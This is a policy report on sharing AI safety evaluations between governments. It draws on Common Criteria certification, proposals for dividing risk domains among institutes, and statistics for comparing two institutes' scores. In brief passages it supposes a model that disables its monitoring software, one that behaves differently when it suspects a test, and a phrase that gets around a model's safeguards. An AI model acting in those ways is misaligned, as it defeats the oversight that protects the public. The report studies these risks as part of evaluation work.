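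A country that wants to issue certificates normally joins as an accepting member first. Experts from existing issuing members then observe its certifier at work on real products, a step known as shadow certification. Poland joined in December 2018 and became an issuing member in February 2023. Belgium joined in 2024, also aiming to become an issuing member, after building its expertise with the Netherlands, Germany and France, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Another major step towards cybersecurity certification*.

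The checks continue after a country becomes an issuing member. About every five years, experts from other issuing members examine its certifier's procedures and some of its completed cases. The certifier supervises its laboratories, which also need accreditation. An accepting member therefore relies on checks it may have taken no part in.

A country with issuing status may still issue few certificates. In 2025 the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* included 1,794 valid certificates, of which France had issued 407, the Netherlands 300 and Germany 252. Norway had issued five, Poland four and Qatar one. A small country doesn't need its own certifier to use certified products, but it may still want one to build expertise or support local companies.

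Some countries have moved from issuing certificates to only accepting them. New Zealand gave up its issuing status in October 2021 because accepting status better reflected the effort it was putting in. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, that British demand was limited, and that a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. Britain still accepts other members' certificates and said it would keep helping to write profiles, so it can still influence what laboratories test.

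### Why recognition narrowed in 2014

The standard has seven assurance levels. At level 1, the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as its documents describe. Higher levels require more evidence about the design and more thorough testing, and level 7 requires mathematical proof of parts of the design. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme points out that a higher level means the laboratory has verified the maker's claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure.

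Under the original arrangement of 2000, members accepted certificates up to level 4 for any product. But two firewalls with level 4 certificates could be hard to compare, because each maker could choose which functions to claim and which parts to leave out. The deeper tests also depended more on the laboratory's judgement. In 2012 the arrangement's management committee called for results that were comparable, reproducible and affordable, and the members revised the arrangement in 2014.

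Member governments now accept certificates at levels 1 and 2 for any product, but accept levels 3 and 4 only if the product follows a profile developed by an international technical group. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, members should treat a certificate at level 3 or above without such a profile as a level 2 certificate. A buyer can still read the rest of the public report, but the buyer's government has not agreed to rely on the testing beyond level 2.

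The United States goes further and requires each product to match its profile exactly. Patel explains that this makes products of the same type easier to compare than level-based certificates do, but gives up the graded depth of the seven levels.

Many makers still pay for more testing than the worldwide arrangement recognises. Of the 1,794 valid certificates in the 2025 list, 519 were at level 5 or higher, and France, the Netherlands and Germany had issued 500 of these. At least by this measure, the ability to do the deepest evaluations was concentrated in those three countries.

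### Higher levels in Europe

European governments had a smaller arrangement that recognised some of this deeper testing. Under the agreement of SOG-IS (2010), a group of senior officials for information security, members accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. They accepted higher levels only in named technical fields, and only from members that had qualified in the relevant field. These fields included smart cards and similar devices, and hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals.

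| Arrangement | Accepted for any product | Accepted under extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, from 2000 | Levels 1–4 | None |
| Worldwide, since 2014 | Levels 1–2 | Up to level 4 with an internationally developed profile |
| European group, from 2010 | Levels 1–4 | Higher levels in named fields, from qualified members |

Recognising deep testing only in particular fields made the results easier to compare. For smart cards, certifiers, laboratories and card makers kept a common list of attacks and a system for scoring their difficulty. An attack scored more points if it took more time, expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. A report that a card resisted a highly capable attacker could therefore mean roughly the same thing whether it came from a French or a German laboratory. A country that was good at testing smart cards could qualify in that field without being able to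 test payment terminals.

The EU has replaced this agreement among governments with a scheme based on EU law. The European Commission built the new scheme on the older group's procedures. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)* describes the new scheme as voluntary, with two assurance levels, and says that 17 EU countries already used the older framework. Certificates under the new scheme are valid in all 27 member states.

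Since March 2026, the EU's national schemes can no longer issue new certificates, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. Private certifiers can issue certificates under the EU scheme. One such certifier belongs to atsec, which also owns laboratories. It has approved two of those laboratories and plans to work with both, so the same corporate group can test and certify a product. National authorities must still authorise both the tester and the certifier.

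Recognition outside Europe was a concern from the start. Eurosmart (2023), which represents the digital security industry, called it a "significant uncertainty" and urged EU states to keep the worldwide arrangement's rules until the new scheme had an equivalent agreement. Accepting members also have much at stake, since seven EU countries had issued 1,170 of the 1,794 valid certificates (65%). atsec expects to keep working with the Swedish national certifier under both systems, so they appear to be coexisting for now.

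### Cost, delay and patches

Evaluations often take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. A large router maker can spread this cost over many sales, but a small company may have to stay out of the market. Patel argues that makers cause much of the delay, for example by claiming functions their product lacks, and could avoid it by running the published tests before they hire a laboratory. This is plausible, but Patel's direct experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and the paper doesn't measure how common each problem is.

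France and Germany have also tried a cheaper kind of certificate, for which the laboratory has a fixed time to test the product. They accept each other's certificates of this kind under a separate agreement, published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Fixing the testing time keeps the cost down and gives both countries a common measure of effort, but a laboratory may run out of time before it finds a serious flaw.

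A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. If the Canadian company fixes a dangerous flaw in its router a month after certification, the Australian government must choose between the flawed certified version and a safer uncertified one. The company can ask the certifier to extend the certificate to a minor update without a full evaluation, but attackers may exploit the flaw before the certifier finishes. Certificates stay on the worldwide list of valid products for five years, during which a router might receive dozens of updates.

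### Flaws in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched certified products with a public American database of security flaws and found at least one known flaw in 88 of 1,631 products with valid certificates, or about 5%. In a sample checked by hand, 89% of the product matches were correct. The true share is probably higher, because many flaws, especially those in smart cards, never enter the database.

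Of the flaws found in products with valid or expired certificates, 59% became public after certification, too late for the laboratory to look them up. The other 41% were already public. Some of the products with those flaws may have included a fix, but the public documents often don't make this clear.

The search for flaws is also narrower than buyers may assume. Patel explains that for products that follow a profile, the laboratory usually considers only an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Even a more demanding evaluation can miss a serious flaw. In 2017 researchers announced ROCA, a fault in how some Infineon chips generated encryption keys that could let an attacker work out a secret key from the public one. Some of the affected chips had high-level certificates.

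Estonia's identity cards had this fault despite having a French certificate. In June 2017 EU governments received a warning that named two affected products but not the maker of the chip. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty code, so its government didn't learn of the problem until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the fault and found 119 more certificates that referred to those products. Governments that rely on a shared assessment therefore need a record of who has used it, so that they can warn everyone if it turns out to be wrong.

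The same study also found that, among products with known flaws, those with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws (a rank correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1). The level had almost no link to the number of flaws. The analysis left out smart cards and can't show that the extra testing caused the difference, since products at higher levels may be simpler or have more careful makers. Still, the result is some evidence that certification is more than paperwork.

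A harder criticism to answer is that the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. A strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one, as a strict reference state can in the EU's decentralised drug procedure. The national certifier's review and visits by foreign experts reduce this risk, but neither repeats the whole evaluation.

### The national security exception

The CCRA says that members "should" recognise one another's certificates, but a member may refuse if recognition would conflict with its laws or official duties. It may also refuse if it plans to use the product to protect classified information, but only for that use. For example, Australia could accept the Canadian router's certificate for its tax office and still have its own experts test the router for the defence ministry.

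A fair criticism of this exception is that it removes recognition where security matters most, but governments with secrets to protect might have refused to join without it. Governments can also still use foreign evaluations under the exception. American agencies need certified products for national security systems, and 52 products that atsec evaluated under Swedish, German or Italian schemes are on the American list. The United States can use European evaluations for sensitive purchases while controlling the profiles that the products must meet.

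### How close this is to AI evaluation

The Common Criteria arrangement resembles AI evaluation more closely than the drug and measurement schemes do, because the products are largely software, their makers want to protect secrets, and only some governments can test them. Governments without a certifier can still benefit from shared assessments, and even a rich country such as Britain chose to do without one.

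But the standard works best for tests that can be written in advance. A laboratory can try all twelve encryption methods on a list, but there is no complete list of the ways a model might help an attacker. Patel notes that it isn't clear what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should state, because the component's behaviour is learned and testers can find its failures only by searching for them.

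Testing an AI model's hacking ability is therefore more like searching for unknown flaws, where the result depends on the evaluator's skill and time. This is the area where governments have been most cautious about accepting one another's work. They limited worldwide recognition to the lower levels of testing. Only a small group accepted one another's deeper tests, and only for product types with agreed attacks and scoring. An AI agreement that covered all risks from the start would go well beyond this precedent.

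The French and German fixed-time certificates may be a more useful example. If two AI bodies each spent 20 staff-days trying to get a model to break into a practice network, their partners would at least know how much effort each had made. The bodies would still have to agree on the testers' skills and tools.

Funding would be harder to arrange. Router makers pay for evaluations because some governments won't buy routers without a certificate, and Britain's scheme closed partly because demand was weak. Few AI developers face such a requirement, but even a small government could set one for the models its ministries buy, and a group of governments with the same requirement would have more influence. The requirement would do little to help evaluators get pre-deployment access, since ministries usually buy models that are already on the market.

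The national security exception would probably matter more for AI. Hacking and biological weapons are both matters of national security, so a general exception could cover most of the results worth sharing. The Common Criteria rule on classified information is a better model because it lets a government repeat the tests for one sensitive use and accept its partner's findings for the rest.

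## Dividing AI evaluation by risk domain

European software certifiers accepted one another's most thorough tests only in particular fields, such as smart cards. Several policy groups have proposed dividing AI evaluation in a similar way, so that one body might lead on cyber-attacks and another on biological weapons. Most of these proposals date from 2024, when some of the Network's members had barely begun to hire. They give good reasons to specialise but much less guidance on which body should lead on which risk.

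### The proposals

Soon after the Seoul summit of May 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that countries might divide evaluation by geography or theme to make it more efficient. It doesn't say how a geographical division would work. Dividing by region makes sense for languages and local kinds of fraud, but less sense for malicious code, which a capable model can write anywhere.

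A second article on the site, *Safer together* by the non-profit The Future Society, argues that each institute could concentrate on what it does best or worries about most, which would reduce competition for scarce staff. In its example, some institutes handle AI incidents and others do technical evaluations, which divides the work by task instead of by risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines the two approaches, suggesting that one institute might study how models work internally and another how much they improve people's skills in biology. Neither proposal specifies whether an institute leading on biology would write the tests, run them, interpret the results or do all three.

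*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three tiers of membership. The tiers were meant to let the Network admit more countries without losing its ability to do difficult technical work.

| Tier | Who belongs | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the Network |
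| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is new | Join working groups, use some resources and observe decisions | Contribute to working groups and share information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects and use some resources | Give expert advice |

Most of the work would happen in working groups, some permanent and some set up for a single project. Members would ideally join according to their expertise, and a common fund could support those that lack money. Bodies might share methods for testing national-security risks only if their governments already exchange intelligence.

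The proposal doesn't say which member should lead on which risk, or how to choose between two candidates. It also ranks whole countries, although a body can be strong on one risk and weak on another. In 2024 Kenya had not yet said whether it would set up an institute, so it would probably have been an associate. As an associate, it could not have led a group on fraud, even though its staff wrote fraud tasks for the joint exercise the following year.

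*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it premature to assign responsibilities because most of the network's members were only months old. It said the American, British and Singaporean institutes could do more of the work in the meantime, while members such as Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialised ways. CSIS expected these roles to change, and within a year Australia had run its own tests in two joint exercises. CSIS didn't say how experienced a body should be before it takes a lead, or who should judge this.

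*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford paper by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, gives the most detailed criteria for deciding whether a government body, a contractor, an independent group or an AI company should develop a given test. It applies nine criteria in two steps. The first step identifies who is capable of developing the test, which depends on expertise, security clearance, access to the model and money. The second selects the most suitable of these candidates, based on speed, independence and whether a government could detect a bad test.

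They apply the criteria to three cases. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may need classified information and extensive access, so government bodies should develop it themselves. A study of whether a model helps people use public information for the same purpose needs biologists but probably no clearance, so governments could pay several outside groups to develop it. They could do the same for hacking tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Because the two biology evaluations call for different developers, a plan that assigned all of biology to one lead would be too crude.

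The Oxford criteria mainly help a country divide work within its borders. To divide work between countries, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies might develop the tests that need the most access, and perhaps run the most critical ones for everyone else. They don't say which institute should evaluate which risk.

### Leads that members have already taken

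The Network's members have begun to specialise without an overall plan. The table lists the main fields led by one or two of them.

| Field | Leading members | Work so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity strands of two joint exercises |
| Biology and chemistry | United Kingdom, United States | Tested models on biology together in 2024; the American body also has a partnership on chemical tests |
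| Fraud and data leaks | Singapore | Led a joint strand in 2025, then tested data leaks with South Korea |
| Languages | Singapore, Japan | Led the exercise in ten languages |
| Measurement methods | United States, France | Wrote guidance that other members use |

France can build on the experience of LNE, a testing organisation that belongs to its national institute and has reported more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years (LNE, 2025). According to UK AISI, members divided some of the Network's open questions between them in July 2026, with Singapore, Canada and France each writing one paper. Work like this is easy to divide because any member can read a paper and ignore advice it disagrees with, whereas a partner's finding that a model can't break into a bank is much harder to check.

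The leads fit the proposals' idea that bodies should do what they are good at, but the bodies have not spread their work evenly across the risks. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reported in 2024 that the British, American, Japanese and EU bodies had all committed to evaluating advanced models. All four were worried about chemical and biological risks, cybercrime and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The British body, the AI Security Institute, has since become active in most of these areas and others. In June 2026, for example, it published a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. If Britain ends up leading on every serious risk, the Network will rely mainly on one institute instead of dividing the work among ten.

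### When a small body should take a lead

It can make sense for a small body to lead in a risk domain even when a large body could do the work faster. In an invented example, a large body needs 4 staff-weeks to test a model's hacking ability and 2 to test whether it helps with local kinds of fraud, while a small body needs 20 staff-weeks for the hacking test and 4 for the fraud test. The small body takes five times as long on hacking but only twice as long on fraud, so it makes sense for it to lead on fraud and leave the large body more time for hacking.

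| Arrangement | Large body | Small body | Total staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do everything | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| The large body does both tests and shares the results | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The large body tests hacking and the small one tests fraud | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The large body tests fraud and the small one tests hacking | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The large body is faster at both tests, so the total time spent is lowest if it does all the work. But if the small body takes over the fraud test, the large body saves 2 weeks, and its time may be scarcer than the small body's. The large body could do half of another hacking test in those 2 weeks, whereas the small body could do only a fifth of one in the 4 weeks its fraud test takes. The small body therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in fraud testing, because it gives up less hacking testing to do it, even though it is slower.

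The small body spends four weeks to save the large body two, so the division is worthwhile if a week of the large body's time is worth more than twice as much as a week of the small body's. That could easily be true just before a release, if the large body alone has access to the model and the developer allows three weeks for testing. In a quiet month, the large body might as well do both.

The example assumes that:

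- both bodies do equally good tests and can use each other's results
- both have the access they need to the same version of the model
- the large body can use the time it saves, although a fraud specialist may not be much help with hacking
- reading reports and coordinating take no time.

The last assumption is clearly false. If it takes half a week to read a partner's report on one test, the total rises from 6 to 7 weeks when the large body does both tests, and from 8 to 9 when the two bodies divide them. Dividing the tests then saves the large body only 1.5 weeks and takes 3.5 more weeks of the small body's time. It makes sense only if a week of the large body's time is worth at least 2.3 times as much as a week of the small body's.

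It is also doubtful that the two teams' tests would be equally good, and the small body's may be better. A London team could finish a fraud test in two weeks but leave out the payment service that most Kenyans use. In that case, the Kenyan team's test would take four weeks but be better.

### When a risk needs two leads

Under specialisation, as with shared drug assessments, a mistake by the body leading on a risk domain affects everyone who relies on its results. Suppose a tester misses a real danger one time in five. Adding a second, equally good tester reduces the chance that both miss it to one in 25 (1/5 × 1/5) if their errors are independent, but the chance stays at one in five if the second tester uses the same method and makes the same errors.

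Real testers are usually somewhere in between. If each misses a danger with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability that both miss it is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, this gives 4% for independent errors, 12% for a correlation of 0.5 and 20% for identical errors. So a second lead should write its own tasks, do its own elicitation and, at least some of the time, use different software and a different automated judge. Thurnherr also argued that some duplication can be important in a young field.

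A rough calculation can help to decide whether a second test is worth the staff time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. With one tester, the chance that the ability exists and goes unnoticed is 2%. A second independent tester lowers this to 0.4%, a reduction of 1.6 percentage points. If the second test takes 4 staff-weeks, it is worthwhile when the harm from missing the danger would be equivalent to losing more than 4/0.016, or 250, staff-weeks. The harm from a successful attack on a national bank would probably be far greater than that, while the harm from a chatbot that sometimes helps users infringe copyright might not be. If the two testers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold doubles to 500 staff-weeks.

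A third tester adds less than the second. If all three are independent, the third lowers the chance that every tester misses an existing danger from 4% to 0.8%, or by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 16 points for the second. More testers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a danger in 5% of safe models, two independent testers will produce at least one false alarm in nearly 10% of them. The two leads therefore have to publish and explain their disagreements instead of simply adopting the more worrying result.

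AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on AI companies to let several outside organisations work inside them on a range of priority risks and share how their conclusions differ. The letter concerns private evaluators, but the reasoning applies equally to governments.

Having two lead bodies for a risk domain makes most sense where a missed danger could cause severe harm and the result depends heavily on the tester's skill, as with cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. For fraud, data leaks and the quality of safeguards in a particular language, one lead is probably enough if another body repeats a sample of the work. The EU's drug regulators pay for a second assessor on every new medicine in the centralised procedure, but AI bodies have too few specialists to do this for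 every risk.

The two leads should also not depend on the same government's goodwill, as the American hold of September 2026 showed. The EU's AI Office would be a reasonable second lead on cyber-attacks, alongside Britain. It ran cyber tests in the third joint exercise and has legal powers over models on the European market, though probably not over most unreleased ones.

### Tests that need secret knowledge

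Some tests are hard to share. A body that checks a model's advice on biological or nuclear weapons may need secret information to know whether the advice is correct, and it can't show that information to partners. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the United States has had a classified process for testing AI models since June 2026. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that in some cases only authorised government bodies may do the testing.

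The need for security clearances limits specialisation in biology less than it may seem. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating that need, since many biological tests measure harmless abilities, such as how well a model helps troubleshoot a laboratory method. A body without clearance could lead on those tests, while a small group with clearance tested for detailed weapon instructions. Running the harmless tests first could help the smaller group decide which models to examine more closely.

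There is much less room to divide the work on nuclear weapons, because governments keep most of the important design information secret. Of the Network's ten members, only the United States, the United Kingdom and France have nuclear weapons, so they are the natural leads. The others would probably get a short conclusion with little evidence and have to decide how far to trust it, but most of them would otherwise have no test.

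### Risks without a volunteer

If members choose their own subjects, several may pick the same risk and leave other risks uncovered. A body has little reason to volunteer for work that is expensive, earns little credit or might embarrass companies its government wants to promote. None of the three joint exercises had a strand on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or on loss of control. Individual members do work on some of these risks, but their partners can't count on receiving the findings.

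Gaps can also appear within a risk that already has a lead. The July 2026 guidance by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly concerns tests of what a model can do and leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. This matters a great deal for loss of control, because a model that can switch off its monitoring software may almost never do so, or may do so whenever the software slows down its work. If one member tests for this ability but nobody tests how likely the model is to use it, a government could easily mistakenly believe that the Network has covered the risk.

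CSIS suggested that members might draw up a comprehensive list of the risks they will test. If the list named a lead for each risk and left a blank where there was none, ministers could see the gaps. Members could then fill them from a common fund, or agree that whoever leads on a popular subject also takes a turn at an unpopular one. The list alone would cost little and would be useful even if members agreed on nothing else.

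### Risks that combine

Dividing evaluations by risk domain can miss dangers that span more than one domain. For example, an agent might write a convincing message in Swahili to get a bank employee's password, then use it to enter the bank's network. A fraud test might end when the employee gives up the password, and a hacking test might start without a password, so neither would cover the whole attack.

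Suppose the agent gets the password in 50% of attempts and, once it has the password, breaks in 60% of the time. The whole attack then works in 30% of attempts. If neither lead tests break-ins with the password, and the hacking lead finds a 10% success rate without it, its report will be accurate but will badly understate the danger to the bank.

The two leads could deal with this by running a few combined tests on each important model. One of the temporary working groups that Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed would suit this well, because it could bring the leads together for one project and then dissolve. The leads would also have to tell each other quickly about weaknesses that affect every risk. If the fraud team finds a phrase that gets around a model's safeguards, the biology team needs to know before it finishes its own tests.

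### Small bodies that get only the translation work

Rich institutes could keep all the interesting subjects and leave translation to the others. The joint exercises give some evidence for this worry. According to the 2026 study by Adan and colleagues, four members other than the leaders contributed substantially to the design of the 2025 test of agents, and of these four, only Kenya had no documented model runs.

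Leading the work on local fraud would let such a body design and run the tests itself, provided that the role came with access to models and computing power. The computing need not cost much. If a fraud suite had 80 tasks with ten attempts at each, and each attempt used 100,000 tokens at $5 per million, one full run would cost $400. Salaries would cost more, so a common fund that paid only for computing would leave most of the expense uncovered.

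Language work can also be worth leading, because richer partners can't easily check automated judges' scoring of Kiswahili answers. It is a poor role only if the reviewers have no say over the questions or the scoring.

Some countries may be too small to lead on a risk domain alone. Several countries with similar languages and payment systems could set up a regional institute and lead on a domain together. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) reports on an expert workshop in Oxford that discussed regional institutes. The EU already takes part in the Network as a single member, although France also has its own seat.

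### Partners that withdraw

*Safer together* warned in 2024 that relying too much on partners could be very damaging if political changes or diplomatic tensions ended the cooperation. Something like this has already happened to joint testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the United States withdrew from its commitments to joint tests, and describes the Network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal". That description seems too strong for the Network as a whole, since NIST says that the American center hosted the members' December 2025 meeting in San Diego and contributed to the guidance that followed. But the reported withdrawal is a fair warning for anyone who plans to rely on an American lead for test results.

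The more leads there are, the more likely it is that at least one will withdraw. If five risks each have one lead, and each lead has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance that at least one risk loses its lead is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If each risk also has a deputy who is equally likely to withdraw, the chance that some risk loses both is about 5%, assuming withdrawals are independent. A political dispute could remove several members at once, so the real chance of losing both would be higher than 5%.

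A deputy needs the lead's tasks, code and logs in advance, and has to practise by running part of the suite every year. For serious risks, the second lead can double as the deputy. For other risks, preparing a deputy takes little work compared with rebuilding a team after a partner leaves. The deputy would still need its own access to models.

Governments can also make separate agreements with partners they trust. Under their memorandum of May 2026, Britain and Australia aim to jointly research how to measure and manage AI risks, according to the Australian Government. Such an agreement is easier to negotiate than a plan for ten members, and the two countries could use it to try dividing risks between them. However, it doesn't help members that no one has chosen as a partner.

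### Who could choose the leads

Nobody can order a member of the Network to take a lead. The United Kingdom's role as coordinator is to support cooperation among members, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, so it could collect offers and publish a list of leads. But it would have a conflict of interest if it had to choose between itself and another candidate.

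A secretariat could take over this work. *Safer together*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo, compares three kinds. A secretariat that rotates among members would spread influence, but its priorities might change with each host. A permanent one in a single country would be more stable but might look biased. One inside the UN or the OECD could bring diplomatic protection and a fair way to share costs, but would probably be slow and might make companies less willing to share their models. They preferred a small secretariat with permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States, and up to three rotating ones. That made sense in 2024, when those two countries had the most developed institutes. It is less attractive now that the American center has stopped publishing its research.

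CSIS noted that the Network makes decisions by consensus or lets members opt in, and proposed giving more say to members who contribute more. This would reward members for doing useful work. But if the Network measured contributions by money and staff, Britain would lead on nearly every risk and Kenya on none. It would be fairer to choose a lead for each risk separately, based on the quality of each candidate's previous tests and how much other members had used them.

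An opt-in system is the most realistic choice. Bodies would volunteer to lead on specific risks, and the coordinator would publish a list of the volunteers and the risks nobody had taken. Each member would then decide whose findings to use. If two capable bodies volunteered for the same serious risk, the Network could keep both. If they volunteered for the same minor risk, a few members with no stake in it could choose between them. A body should probably lead for no more than about two years at a time, since its staff and access can change quickly.

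Members are most likely to volunteer for work they can already afford, so whoever pays for the rest will strongly influence who leads. For now, Britain would most likely be paying, and it would have that influence even if the other members formally chose the leaders.

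## Recognising another country's AI evaluation results

When one country's body leads on a risk, other governments must decide how much its results count at home. In 2024 *Safer together* suggested mutual recognition, under which a model tested by one member of the Network would gain credibility with all members. Members would save resources by not repeating tests, and developers would face lower costs and less bureaucracy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says companies would like to avoid giving each institute access in a different way, supplying the same information repeatedly, and waiting through many rounds of tests that produce the same evidence.

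Recognising another country's results would help a small state more by giving it information than by saving it time. Kenya, for example, has no documented access to unreleased models, so it has no tests of them that those results could replace. Recognition could give it findings it cannot get any other way, if the tester shares them.

Developers would not save much at first either, because only a few governments test models before release. The savings would grow if more governments made tests compulsory. If ten governments each required a three-week test and ran them one after another, a developer would wait 30 weeks.

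### What governments have agreed so far

No government appears to have agreed to accept another's evaluation of an advanced AI model in place of its own. The closest commitment is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the leaders of nine countries signed on 9 November. Four of them (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) belong to the Network. Nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, also signed. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would make results easier to find and compare, but no signatory has to act on another's findings.

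In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had called for compulsory testing before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. They did not say whose evaluations governments should trust. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, signed neither document.

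Agreements between two governments are mostly about methods. The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to align their scientific approaches and run at least one joint test, according to the US Department of Commerce. The EU and Singapore agreed on joint tests, benchmarks and work on standards, according to EU Reporter. *Australia and UK strengthen partnership*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists similar aims for those two countries. Two bodies that use the same methods are more likely to get the same result, but neither has promised to use the other's results.

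Governments can also draw up a "crosswalk", which maps one country's framework to another's. A crosswalk might show that a Singaporean rule on recording a model's failures corresponds to a paragraph in an American framework. A company could then reuse its paperwork, but the crosswalk would not show the Singaporean government how good the company's tests were.

Recognition would go further. If Australian law required a hacking test and Australia recognised British results, a British test would satisfy the requirement. One option in *Looking ahead* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is a step in this direction. The British institute and the EU's AI Office would align how they set and measure risk thresholds so that each could recognise the other's measurements. Aligning methods before recognising results seems the right order.

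The word "recognition" can also overstate a country's progress. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries partly on mutual recognition of certification, and one criterion is whether the national accreditation body has signed an international accreditation arrangement. These arrangements cover laboratories that test water, food and machine parts, so a country can meet the criterion without accepting any AI evaluations from abroad.

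### What a transferable result has to record

A government that receives a score of 64 out of 100 needs to know how the tester got it. The Network's July 2026 guidance recommends keeping most of the information in the table.

| What to record | Why the receiving body needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and which company hosted it | A developer can change a closed model without changing its name, and some hosts run a weaker version |
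| Safeguards on, reduced or off | With safeguards off, the score shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from it |
| Tools | A model that can run code or search the web may solve tasks that it would otherwise fail |
| Elicitation effort | A low score may mean only that the testers spent a day on prompts where an attacker would spend a month |
| Number of attempts at each task | More attempts give the model more chances to succeed |
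| Scoring method | Automated judges make mistakes, and there are several ways to combine repeated attempts |
| Depth of access | Testers who see only the model's answers can miss things that its internal workings would reveal |
| Signs that the model suspected a test | It may have behaved differently from how it would in ordinary use |

The entry on safeguards matters a good deal for American results. In May 2026 the American center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers may give it models with reduced or removed safeguards for national security tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A foreign official who didn't know this could easily mistake a high score for evidence that the product on sale is dangerous.

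The scoring method can change a result even if nobody disputes what the model did. Suppose the model gets ten attempts at a task and succeeds in three. An evaluator who averages the attempts records 30%. An evaluator who counts a task as solved after a single success records a pass, and one who requires a majority of successes records a failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to document how they combined the attempts. If they also keep the log of every attempt, a partner can recalculate the score using its own method.

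An evaluator's depth of access matters more when it finds no dangerous capability than when it finds one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. If an evaluator with an ordinary customer's access gets a model to break into a practice network, the finding stands, because more access could only have made the task easier. If the evaluator fails, the model may still have the ability. A partner can therefore accept a well-documented success with fewer questions than a failure.

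### Comparing two bodies' scores

Before two bodies accept each other's results, they can test the same model and see whether their scores agree. In an invented example, the British and Japanese institutes each draw 100 hacking tasks at random from the same large pool. The model gets one attempt at each task. It solves 64 of the British institute's tasks and 48 of the Japanese institute's. The institutes can compare the scores with the normalised difference *E*, which measurement institutes use to compare calibrations:

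1. The standard uncertainty of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Britain this is √(0.64 × 0.36/100), or 4.8 percentage points. For Japan it is √(0.48 × 0.52/100), or 5.0 points.
2. Doubling these figures gives the expanded uncertainties, 9.6 and 10.0 points.
3. The combined expanded uncertainty is √(9.6² + 10.0²), or about 13.9 points.
4. The gap between the scores is 16 points, so *E* is 16/13.9, or about 1.15.

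Because *E* is above 1, the results disagree. If the two institutes had tested in the same way, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The cause may be a mistake or just a difference in elicitation, so the institutes should compare their records before a third country relies on either score.

A low *E* is easy to get with a small sample. If each institute had used only 50 tasks and the model had solved 32 and 24, the success rates would still be 64% and 48%, but *E* would be about 0.8 and the results would appear to agree. A recognition agreement should therefore set a maximum uncertainty as well as a maximum *E*. Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve the problem, because ten attempts at each of ten tasks provide much less information about the whole pool than one attempt at each of 100.

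The formula for *E* doesn't apply if both institutes use the same 100 tasks, because it treats their scores as independent. A task that is hard in London will usually be hard in Tokyo too, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. The institutes should instead make a paired comparison, comparing their results task by task.

Suppose the model solves 64 of the shared tasks in the British runs and 56 in the Japanese runs. It solves 54 in both and fails 34 in both, so these 88 tasks contribute nothing to the gap. Of the other 12, it solves ten only in the British runs and two only in the Japanese runs. If the two set-ups were equally good, each of the 12 would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen about 4% of the time. The institutes therefore probably have a real difference to investigate, which they would have missed with the formula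 for separate samples, because it gives an *E* of about 0.6.

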